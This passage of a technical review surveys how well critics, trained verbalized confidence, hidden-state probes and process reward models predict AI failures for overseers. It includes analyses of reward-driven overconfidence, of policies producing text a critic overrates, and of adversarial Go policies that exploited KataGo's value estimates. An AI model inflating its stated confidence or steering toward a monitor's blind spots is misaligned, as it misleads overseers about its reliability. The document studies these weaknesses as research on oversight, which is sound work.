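The derivation assumes that nothing else in the reward depends on p. Verbalized confidence is part of the policy's output, so training shifts it towards whatever increases reward. Suppose people rate confident-sounding answers more highly, and their ratings add 0.2p to the reward. The expected reward becomes 2pq − p² + 0.2p, which is highest at p = q + 0.1. The reward-maximizing policy therefore overstates every probability by 0.1, up to the limit of 1, and further training makes the overstatement more consistent.

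A critic's output isn't one of the policy's actions. If the critic is trained on the 0-or-1 outcome, the policy's other rewards don't change the critic's target, and the policy can raise the critic's estimate only indirectly, by producing text that the critic overrates.

Rewarding calibration may also affect the accuracy of the answers. Ma and colleagues found that RLCR scored 32.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, compared with 40.0% for plain GRPO. They attribute such losses to a conflict in overconfident models, where the changes that most improve accuracy partly work against those that most improve calibration. Their proof treats the success rate as a fixed target while confidence changes. But a model that gets more answers right at the same level of confidence is less overconfident, and under squared error, including this effect removes the conflict.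 Damani and colleagues measured smaller losses from RLCR, of 0.9 percentage points on the questions used for training and 0.2 on mathematics.

DCPO, the method Ma's team propose, gives solution tokens credit only for correctness and confidence tokens credit only for the quality of the forecast. This makes verbalized confidence more like a critic, although one network still produces both the solution and the confidence. Averaged over the five maths benchmarks, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. When the two kinds of token shared credit, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its calibration error rose to 0.258.

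DCPO's confidence reward has a theoretical weakness. It penalizes the absolute distance between the model's stated confidence and a mixture of the attempt's result and the success rate of its group of attempts, and absolute distance isn't a proper scoring rule. With an even mixture and a true success probability of 0.6, a model that can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones does best by stating 0.8.

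### Trained confidence and a separate classifier

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a numerical confidence score.

Two other forecasters, fitted to the results of the model trained with the ordinary reward, serve as comparisons. One is a classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model that learned to predict whether an answer was correct. It is the closest thing in this experiment to a critic, but its training began only after the policy's had finished, and it saw only complete answers. The other is a linear probe of the policy's hidden states. The last two columns of the table are averages over six unfamiliar question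 sets on trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Signal | AUC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUC, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized, ordinary reward | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Verbalized, RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR was only slightly better than the classifier. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR kept almost all of its ability to rank answers, while the classifier lost much of that ability. Even so, RLCR's calibration error of 0.21 is large for anyone who wants to act on the probabilities.

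RLCR compared less well with the classifier after training on maths problems. The classifier had an AUC of 0.78 and RLCR 0.67, though both had a calibration error of 0.10. Training the model on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis before RLCR let it catch up, but accuracy on unfamiliar questions then fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. A follow-up, *RL-ARC* (October 2026), trains the model with a confidence score for its reasoning as well as one for its answer.

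An overseer could also detect when a model's verbalized confidence is too high without knowing the correct answers. If a model answers the same question several times and gives different answers, at most one can be right, so its confidences in them should add up to no more than 1. For the RLCR model, the sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA but went above 1 on unfamiliar questions.

### A critic and trained confidence on the same model

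The tests on carbohydrates and appliance prices compared the critic with methods that had not been trained to express confidence. Wu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training a model to state its confidence. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 17,000 maths problems in two runs. In one, PPO used the ordinary correctness reward, and the critic's output at the last token served as the forecast. In the other, the model stated a probability p that its answer was correct, and PPO used the reward 2pC − p², where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

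They tested both on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, and on two years of the AIME. They also used SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts and has little in common with the training problems.

| Test | Signal | smECE | AUC | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME | Critic | 0.061 | 0.881 | 38.7% |
| BeyondAIME | Verbalized | 0.177 | 0.902 | 39.5% |
| AIME 2024 | Critic | 0.070 | 0.909 | 70.2% |
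| AIME 2024 | Verbalized | 0.032 | 0.955 | 75.5% |
| AIME 2025 | Critic | 0.042 | 0.938 | 62.7% |
| AIME 2025 | Verbalized | 0.077 | 0.951 | 62.1% |
| SimpleQA | Critic | 0.665 | 0.734 | 3.1% |
| SimpleQA | Verbalized | 0.459 | 0.704 | 5.8% |

On BeyondAIME, the critic's probabilities were much better calibrated than verbalized confidence and had a better Brier score (0.141 against 0.161), but verbalized confidence ranked the answers slightly better. The critic was also better calibrated than every larger model in the comparison, including GPT-5, whose untrained verbalized confidence had a smECE of 0.160. The 4-billion-parameter policy trained with the ordinary reward was badly overconfident. Its verbalized confidence had a smECE of 0.560, although the same PPO run produced the well-calibrated critic.

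On the AIME, each signal was better calibrated in one of the two years, but verbalized confidence ranked answers better in both. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The two runs also produced different policies, and each signal predicted the success of its own policy. The experiment therefore compares two ways of training a policy along with a forecast of its success, which differs slightly from testing which signal better predicts the success of one fixed policy.

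The critic and verbalized confidence both failed as probability estimates on SimpleQA, where the policy was right 3% of the time. The critic's Brier score was 0.525, while a constant forecast of 5% would have scored about 0.03. If nearly all the critic's error was overconfidence, its average output was about 0.7. Verbalized confidence was less inflated, with a Brier score of 0.341.

If an overseer accepts every answer rated above 0.5, wrong answers accepted on the critic's ratings make up at least 73% of all answers, compared with at least 40% for verbalized confidence. These figures are based on the team's count of correct decisions at that cut-off.

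Wu's team conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers to new subjects, and that the critic transfers less well. The calibration results support that comparison, but the critic was slightly better at ranking answers, as measured by AUC. Training on maths raised the AUC of verbalized confidence on SimpleQA from 0.561 to 0.704. The model mostly gained an ability to tell better answers from worse ones, and its stated probabilities remained far too high.

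### Where the critic's output falls

Wu and colleagues also tried using the critic's output at every token to find the faulty step in a solution. In their early experiments, the output dropped when the policy ran into a contradiction, but often not at the earlier error that caused it. It also dropped when the policy started guessing or listing cases, or had used many tokens without much progress. The output rose when the policy verified a conclusion, but not at the steps leading to that conclusion.

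They explain this by the critic's target, which is the chance that the final answer is right, not the correctness of the current step. That is part of the explanation, since a policy that often catches its own mistakes can make one without losing much chance of success. But if the mistake usually leads to a wrong final answer, the true value falls as soon as the policy makes it. A critic whose estimate drops only at the contradiction has missed the error, as the critic in the sin²x example did.

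Verbalized confidence can address individual steps more directly. The team had the model divide its final solution into claims and attach a confidence to each. They had labels only for final answers, so they combined the claims' confidences into one number and applied the same reward to it. Multiplying the confidences worked badly for individual claims, because the model could express strong doubt about the whole answer while rating every claim as fairly safe. Ten claims at 0.8 each, for example, give a product of 0.11. Taking the lowest confidence instead encourages the model to put its doubt on the weakest claim. This raised the AUC from 0.617 to 0.788, with GPT-5 judging which claims were correct.

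The model states these confidences with its finished solution, after its private reasoning. A reader can use them to decide which claims to check, but an overseer can't use them to detect problems during that reasoning.

### Agents that report their confidence as they work

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) recorded the confidence that five models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, stated at each step while researching difficult questions on the web. None had special training for this. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77.05%, but only 30.77% of the attempts succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 64.99%, and the calibration error was still 0.34.

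The final reports were good at ranking, with an average AUC of 0.85, but the halfway reports reached only 0.60 or below. Neither averaging the reports over time nor combining them with token probabilities helped much. The pattern also held when the team asked for confidence in a separate call to the model.

They attribute the poor early ranking to agents changing direction. An agent may be 70% confident in a line of search that it abandons two steps later. On the hardest English-language benchmark, agents explicitly changed direction at least once in 86.8% of attempts, with an average of 8.5 changes per attempt. Confidence had almost no correlation with the outcome before the last change, and the correlation grew steadily afterwards. Agents doing command-line work, where early actions leave lasting effects, changed direction less often, and the confidence they reported halfway through had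 AUCs of 0.66 to 0.78.

Changes of direction may explain the poor ranking, since the outcome may still be undecided halfway through an attempt. But they don't explain the overconfidence, because an agent that can't tell which attempts will succeed could still be calibrated by reporting the 31% success rate every time.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried to train this overconfidence away. A 7-billion-parameter agent did simulated household tasks in ALFWorld and wrote a confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. It was trained using GRPO, with six attempts at each task. Each step earned a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is the final outcome of that attempt, so stated confidence had the same target as a critic. Hathidara tried four versions, each with a small extra term to control how widely the confidences spread.

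After training, the calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this drop came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, partly because failed attempts run longer, and the agent's average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. A constant forecast of 5.7% would have had almost no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054, at best slightly better than the constant forecast.

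They did get better at ranking. Over the first three steps, the AUC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

Hathidara then separated the ability to recognize hard tasks from the ability to recognize failing attempts. When only attempts at the same task were compared, the early AUC was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards, with no clear improvement in any version. The agent had learned to identify tasks it would fail from its first step, before receiving any feedback, but not to tell which of its attempts at a task was going wrong. The test had limited power because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training.

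In a second environment, the text game TextWorld, training raised the same-task AUC by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full episode. Trained verbalized confidence therefore has a similar weakness to the critics tested on maths, which detected hard problems long before they could detect failing attempts.

### Reading the forecast from hidden states

A probe doesn't require a second large network or depend on the policy's choice of words. Researchers usually fit it to the hidden states of a fixed network. A value head is similar, but it usually trains along with the network, and its loss can reshape the hidden states.

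*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested probes on three coding models. The agents attempted 200 Bash tasks, 1,014 SQL database queries and 971 Python exercises, minus a few that the team couldn't evaluate, with up to ten turns for each. The main probe averages the final-layer hidden states from the end of each action in an attempt, reduces the average to 64 numbers and uses logistic regression to estimate the probability of success from them. A second method uses 28 measurements of how far and how steadily the hidden state moves from step to step.

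The comparison methods used only the probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote, either their average or 48 features of how they changed during the attempt. The team fitted every method on four-fifths of the tasks and tested it on the rest, rotating the split until every task had been in the test set. The middle four columns of the table give AUCs.

| Model and task | Success rate | Average token probability | Token-probability pattern | Hidden-state movement | Hidden-state probe | Probe's ECE |
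|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, Bash | 33.5% | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 | 0.070 |
| Qwen 14B, SQL | 71.3% | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 | 0.055 |
| Qwen 14B, Python | 51.0% | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.028 |
| Qwen 7B, Bash | 30.3% | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 | 0.048 |
| Qwen 7B, SQL | 67.4% | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 | 0.038 |
| Qwen 7B, Python | 47.3% | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 | 0.024 |
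| DeepSeek 6.7B, Bash | 22.5% | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 | 0.042 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, SQL | 50.0% | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 | 0.029 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Python | 35.6% | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 | 0.040 |

The probe had the highest AUC in eight of the nine settings and was well calibrated on tasks like those it was trained on. As with Forecaster A, low calibration error alone does not show that a measure can tell successes from failures. For the DeepSeek model on Bash tasks, the average token probability had a calibration error of 0.006 but an AUC of 0.482, slightly below chance.

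Mammen and colleagues propose the probe as a live monitor, but these results come from averages over whole attempts. Each task had only one attempt, so the figures can't separate hard tasks from failing attempts. The comparison included neither critics nor verbalized confidence.

*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with trained verbalized confidence, using a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained only on mathematics. The probe is a small two-layer network trained to predict, from a partial solution, the success rate over several sampled completions. The paper's method, RLCM, also rewards the policy when the probe's output is higher at promising points in a solution than at unpromising ones. The table gives calibration errors.

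| Test | Verbalized, RLCR | Probe, plain GRPO | Probe, RLCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five maths benchmarks | 0.189 | 0.130 | 0.091 |
| Coding | 0.218 | 0.130 | 0.051 |
| Logic | 0.404 | 0.154 | 0.145 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.517 | 0.054 | 0.044 |

Here the probes did better on unfamiliar subjects, the opposite of what Damani and colleagues found. Unlike these probes, Damani's was linear and learned from a single outcome per answer. The RLCR model also answered only 17.3% of the science questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, so something other than poor calibration may have gone wrong. The probe on the plain GRPO model is a cleaner comparison because nothing rewarded that policy for influencing the probe, and it still had lower calibration error than RLCR in every row.

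### What each signal requires

Verbalized confidence is the easiest signal to get, but the wording of the request can change it a great deal. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five models to express their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels such as "fairly confident", and as a choice between answering and passing. The models had no training in stating confidence. Before the experiment, the team set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for calling the formats consistent, but the correlations were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07.

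In the answer-or-pass format, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2 and a pass earned 0, so answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds. The models gave a confidence of 90 or more in 87% of cases, but then passed on more than a quarter of those questions.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared three signals on the same 842 questions, after adjusting each signal's scale on separate data. Verbalized confidence had a Brier score of 0.171, a hidden-state probe 0.152, and agreement among ten sampled answers 0.147. A constant forecast would have scored 0.202. Agreement was the most accurate but took about ten times as much computation.

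The probe ran before the model had written anything, and some of its success came from surface features of the question. In 12 of 24 settings, a classifier that used only the question's words matched or beat the probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked, though probes at deeper layers did better.

| Signal | Access needed | Outcome labels | Extra computation | Sensitivity to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
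| Verbalized, untrained | Text only | Only to check or correct it | A few tokens | High |
| Verbalized, trained | Ability to train the policy | Yes | A training run, plus any written analysis | Not tested across formats |
| Critic | The critic's weights and the policy's text or hidden states | Yes, from the current policy | Up to a second model as large as the policy | No confidence question to reword |
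| Hidden-state probe | The policy's hidden states | Yes | Almost none | No confidence question to reword |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | Only to check or correct it | About ten times as much, with ten samples | No confidence question to reword |

Rewording the task itself can still change the input to a critic or probe, and none of these experiments measured by how much. The compute needed for trained verbalized confidence depends on how much the model writes. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model used 249 tokens per answer with its uncertainty analysis and 113 without it. Mammen and colleagues estimate that their probe adds less than 0.05 milliseconds per action, because the model has already computed the hidden state when it finishes writing the action.

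A developer who trains with PPO already has a critic and outcome labels, and can add a probe with little extra work. A customer who sees only the model's text has to choose between stated confidence and repeated sampling, and repeated sampling is practical only when the task is safe to run several times.

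## Calibration on new tasks and unfamiliar inputs

Critics, trained classifiers and probes all learn from outcomes on one set of tasks, and overseers then use them on others. States that never appear in training don't affect a critic's loss. The critic still estimates a value for such a state, but the estimate depends on how the network happens to generalize from its training data.

Suppose every training problem involves two overlapping sets, as the counting problem does, and solutions that subtract the overlap succeed 90% of the time. The policy then has to count the numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Adding the three sets gives 103, and subtracting the three pairwise overlaps gives 71. The correct answer is 74, because 71 leaves out the three multiples of 30. A critic that learned to give 0.9 to any solution that subtracts its overlaps will give 0.9 to a solution that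 stops at 71, but a critic that learned to check whether each number is counted exactly once will give it a value near 0. Both critics have the same training loss, so the training data does not favour the better one.

A critic can meet unfamiliar cases in several ways. The subject matter may be new, so the cues the critic learned may no longer predict success. The mix of easy and hard tasks may change, so the cues still predict success but imply different probabilities. Or someone may search for inputs that mislead the system, and then good average accuracy offers little protection. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives standard names for two kinds of change, both of which a new subject can bring. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, such as unfamiliar vocabulary. Concept drift is a change in what an input implies, as when a negative word becomes slang for something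 good.

### When the mix of tasks changes

Suppose a policy always solves easy tasks and always fails hard ones, and its critic can only partly tell which is which. The table shows how many attempts succeed at each critic output. Of 1,000 tasks, 600 are easy in the original mix and 200 in the harder mix. The last column shows a new subject where the critic's cues no longer distinguish easy tasks from hard ones.

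| Critic's output | Original mix | Harder mix | New subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 360 of 400 (90%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| 0.6 | 180 of 300 (60%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| 0.2 | 60 of 300 (20%) | 20 of 500 (4%) | 120 of 500 (24%) |
| All attempts | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.42 |

An overseer who accepts everything above 0.5 does well with the original mix, where 77% of accepted results are correct. With the harder mix, the same rule accepts 500 results and only 36% are correct. But the AUC hasn't changed, because easy and hard tasks each get the same spread of scores as before. Raising the threshold to 0.75 leaves 200 accepted results, 60% of them correct, and every remaining group is more likely than not to succeed.

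The overseer can also correct the probabilities by dividing the odds behind every score by a single number. The overall odds of success have fallen from 1.5 to 0.25, so that number is 6. An output of 0.9 means odds of 9, which become 1.5, or a probability of 0.6. The overseer can estimate the new success rate from 100 fresh outcomes, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. But no threshold would let the overseer keep a promise that 85% of accepted results will be correct, because even the highest-scoring group succeeds only 60% of the time.

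On the new subject, no score threshold improves accuracy. Accepting every attempt gives 20% correct, accepting those above 0.5 gives 16%, and accepting only the highest scores gives 10%. The critic needs retraining, or the overseer needs another signal. The harder mix and the new subject have the same overall success rate and the same number of attempts at each score, so the overseer can't use those figures to tell the two problems apart. Someone has to check outcomes separately for high and low scores.

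Adjusting for a new success rate doesn't always restore calibration under real shifts. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) tested predictors of an agent's success or failure on language models absent from their training data, using tasks from a single benchmark. Adjusting the odds for each new model's true success rate reduced the pooled calibration gap from 0.106 to 0.042 for failure forecasts, but only from 0.019 to 0.017 for success forecasts. Gaps for individual models remained much larger after the correction, including 0.142 for success forecasts on GPT-5 mini and about 0.11 for failure forecasts on two Claude Opus models. The audit used the true success rates, which an overseer would have to estimate, so these results are close to the best the correction could do.

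### A value head trained on trivia

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran an early test of a learned success predictor on new tasks in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They added a value head to language models with up to 52 billion parameters and trained it to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share of correct answers as the target. A critic estimates the same quantity before the first token of an answer, although in this study the policy stayed fixed.

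The largest model's value head was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. The table shows how it did on other tasks, first after training on trivia alone and then after training on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python programming. Neither version was trained on the school maths problems.

| Test | AUC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUC, broader training | Brier, broader training |
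|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The value head ranked arithmetic questions even better than trivia, but its probabilities were poor. This resembles the harder mix in the worked example, except that the probabilities were too low instead of too high. Story completion is closer to the case where the ranking fails. The value head gave low scores to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always forecasting 0.5.

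The trivia-trained value head was mostly underconfident on new tasks. Broader training improved calibration on the school maths problems, but the head went from underconfident to overconfident on them. An overseer therefore can't correct for miscalibration on a new subject just by lowering every forecast.

Some of what the value head learned did carry over. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model's value head gave an 18% chance of a correct answer. Placing a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised this to 78%, although the head had trained only on questions without articles. Good hints for maths problems also raised the forecast, and incorrect hints raised it too, though by less. AUC on the new tasks generally rose with model size.

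### Process reward models that overestimate success

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Many learn from the success rates of sampled continuations, so they have the same target as a critic. The main difference is that developers usually train a process reward model once and then use it with many policies. It can therefore be wrong because either the problem or the policy is unfamiliar.

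In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested a leading open process reward model with six policies. They estimated the true chance of success by sampling eight continuations from each partial solution. The reward model overestimated success, especially for weaker policies and on AIME problems, which are harder than those in MATH500, a benchmark of competition maths.

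They recalibrated the model by fine-tuning a small part of it on 500 problems similar to those in MATH500, so the AIME was unfamiliar to the recalibrated version too. This version produced a low, a middle and a high forecast instead of just one. Training for the low forecast penalized an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equally large underestimate, so that the true chance of success should be above the low forecast about 90% of the time. The table gives the middle forecast's calibration errors for three of the policies.

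| Policy | MATH500 success rate | Before | After | AIME success rate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.4% | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.098 | 0.086 | 8.9% | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.110 | 0.086 | 14.1% | 0.508 | 0.069 |

The improvement on the AIME is large, but part of it was easy to achieve because success rates were low. The smallest policy solved only 0.4% of AIME problems, so a forecaster that always output zero would also have a calibration error of about 0.004. The stronger policies provide better evidence, although Park's team don't report how well the recalibrated forecasts separated good AIME attempts from bad ones.

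Simpler corrections, such as the odds adjustment in the worked example, change the score without using the content of the problem, and they typically failed on the AIME. They work when a given score is wrong by a similar amount across problems, whereas fine-tuning can correct scores differently for easy and hard problems.

The overestimates lowered accuracy when Park's team used the forecasts to choose how many attempts to make at each problem. For a 99% chance of at least one success, a policy needs 7 independent attempts if each has a 50% chance, but 44 if each has a 10% chance. The original forecasts were so high that the system made about one attempt per problem, and R1-Qwen-7B solved 75.7% of MATH500. With the low recalibrated forecast, it made about 20 attempts per problem and solved 85.7%, close to the 86.4% it solved when it always made 64 attempts.

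In a later study, *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) found larger errors remaining after recalibration. They trained a separate network to convert the process reward model's scores and hidden states into a full range of possible success rates. For R1-Qwen-7B, this cut the calibration error from 0.188 to 0.031 on MATH500, though the test included problems used for fitting. On the AIME, the error fell from 0.770 to 0.423, which is still large. The two studies measured different starting errors for the same policy and process reward model, so their final errors aren't directly comparable.

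Recalibration can also make forecasts worse. When Ma's team applied their method to another process reward model, the Brier score for Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500 rose from 0.143 to 0.216. They warn that their method depends on how well the original scores rank answers and can't turn unreliable scores into a useful forecast. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem with a method based on how often a model's answers agree. One version was well calibrated on familiar data, but did worse than unadjusted token probabilities when the type of maths changed. The relationship it had learned between token probability and agreement appeared to differ between datasets.

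### Separating an unfamiliar problem from an unfamiliar policy

Let r be the process reward model's output, q₁ the success rate of the policy that supplied its training labels, and q₂ the success rate of the policy now in use. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts:

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

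If a value function outputs 0.8 where the original policy would succeed 70% of the time and the new one 40%, its total error for the new policy is 0.4. The value function's error on the original policy accounts for 0.1 of this. The change of policy accounts for the other 0.3, which would remain even if the value function predicted the original policy perfectly.

Qiao's team measured both parts on maths problems with images. When the policy was unchanged, errors centred on zero for familiar problems but were much larger for geometry problems left out of training. With a weaker policy, the outputs were too high on average even for familiar problems, and the bias grew on unfamiliar ones.

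Their remedy uses several reward heads on one network. A second network gives more weight to the heads it predicts will be accurate for the current problem, and a further adjustment gives more weight to heads with lower outputs. Across four benchmarks, the average calibration error fell from 0.257 to 0.186. The adjustment toward lower outputs assumes that the forecasts are too high. It would have made the trivia-trained value head worse on arithmetic, where the forecasts were too low, and it would also be wrong for a policy stronger than the original.

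*$V_0$* (2026) addresses changes in the policy by giving the predictor information about the policy's current abilities. The predictor forecasts success using only this information and the initial question, so it can help an overseer decide which model should attempt a task, but it can't track the attempt as it proceeds.

### What KataGo's win estimates showed in lost games

The board game Go provides the clearest evidence about inputs chosen to mislead. KataGo, an open-source Go program far stronger than any human player, uses one network with a policy head that suggests moves and a value head that estimates the chance of winning. The value head learns from the results of KataGo's games against itself. The program uses both outputs to search through possible future moves.

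In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against a version searching 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. The opponent lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by steering games towards positions that KataGo evaluated incorrectly.

In these games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game. It then collapsed, often one move before KataGo lost a large group of stones and the game with it. In some games the estimate swung widely before settling on a near-certain loss. An overseer who stepped in when the estimate fell below 50% would usually have been too late, and raising the threshold to 95% would have made little difference.

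More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of a sample of 50 games when searching 10 million positions per move. Search corrects a wrong estimate only if it goes far enough down the right line of play, and the network that produced the estimate also guides the search.

Part of the problem may be that the value head learns to predict the outcomes of games the agent plays against a copy of itself, rather than whether a position is safe against every opponent. If neither copy can exploit a weakness, the player in a losing position may go on to win, and the value head learns to rate that position highly. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) used small games with a perfect evaluator to count positions that the evaluator classed as lost but that the same player went on to win in self-play. It concluded that self-play can corrupt training targets in this way. A forecast can therefore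 be well calibrated for self-play and badly wrong against an opponent who plays differently.

Estimates can also be badly wrong without an adversary. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) tested a Go network on a textbook problem with a rare pattern, in which a player gives up stones to capture others. Some of the network's values favoured the wrong side, including one of 0.99 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The study suggests that such patterns may be too rare in the training data.

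### Later defences

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions typical of the attack. A later version of KataGo won all 50 test games against the original adversary while searching only 32 positions per move. Wang's team then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same version searching 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's continued training on attack positions. The second alternated between training KataGo and training its adversary for nine rounds. The third was a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different type of network, to test whether KataGo's design caused its vulnerability.

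| Defence | Against earlier attacks | Against newly trained attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions | Defended well against the original adversary | Lost 56% of games at 65,536 positions per move |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a low single-digit percentage | Lost 42% at 65,536 positions per move |
| Vision transformer | Lost 2.5% to the original adversary at 512 positions per move | Lost 78% at 65,536 positions per move |

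The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a separately trained adversary beat the defended program in 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the original one. People could easily see the similarity, but training on one variation didn't reliably protect the program against the next.

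These game results show how well the whole program played and don't measure its value head separately. They still weaken the case for treating a critic as safe once it handles all known attacks. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that ordinary playing strength in a digital card game can also be a poor guide to how well an agent resists exploitation. Agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to exploit it, although the study ran that test only once per agent.

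### Do the policy and its critic fail together?

An overseer most needs a warning when the policy fails without any sign of trouble. Even a mediocre critic would flag many of these failures if its misses were independent of the policy's failures. But suppose both do worse on unfamiliar tasks, which make up 5% of the total. The policy fails 5% of familiar tasks, and the critic flags 90% of those failures. On unfamiliar tasks, the policy fails 60% of the time, and the critic flags only 10% of the failures. The critic still flags 59% of all failures, but 85% of those it misses are on unfamiliar tasks.

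A critic is particularly prone to sharing its policy's blind spots because the policy's choices determine what the critic learns from. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a chess position that was objectively losing, with a value of −0.82 on a scale where 0 is even, but for which the network's output was 0.004. Standard search avoided the position during self-play for other reasons, so no game result corrected the estimate. The paper's search method seeks out such positions so that the next round of training can correct the network's estimates.

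KataGo's two heads failed on the same positions, as one would expect, since they share a network. But other programs with their own networks were vulnerable too. The adversary had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A human expert who had studied the adversary's games beat several programs without computer help. The vision transformer had the same weakness, although it had a different design and trained on its own self-play games. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect self-play training, which all these programs share. A second critic with separate weights may add less protection than expected if it is trained in the same way.

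Language models provide more mixed evidence. Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different training data, using only trivia questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. The first model's value head forecasts averaged 0.463 on questions that only the first model got right and 0.408 on those that only the second got right. The second model's value head forecasts averaged 0.477 on questions that only the second model got right and 0.409 on the rest. Each value head therefore contained some information about its own model, but much of its forecast reflected how hard a question was for both.

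They also trained value heads on each model's outcomes, starting from either that model or the other one. For the first model's outcomes, the AUC was 0.863 with either starting point. For the second model's outcomes, it was 0.872 when starting from the second model and 0.846 when starting from the first. A critic built on a different model may therefore lose little accuracy. It may also have different blind spots if that model had different training data, but the experiment didn't test this.

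A value head that shares a network with its policy does not have to fail when the policy does. A language model has to produce some answer even when it is likely to be wrong, but the value head can give that answer a low score, as with the 18% forecast for the rodeo question. The critic described earlier was also well calibrated on hard maths problems, even though its policy's stated confidence was far too high, but it lost that calibration on factual questions. Outcome training can bring out information about likely failure that is missing from the policy's answers, at least on tasks like those in the training data.

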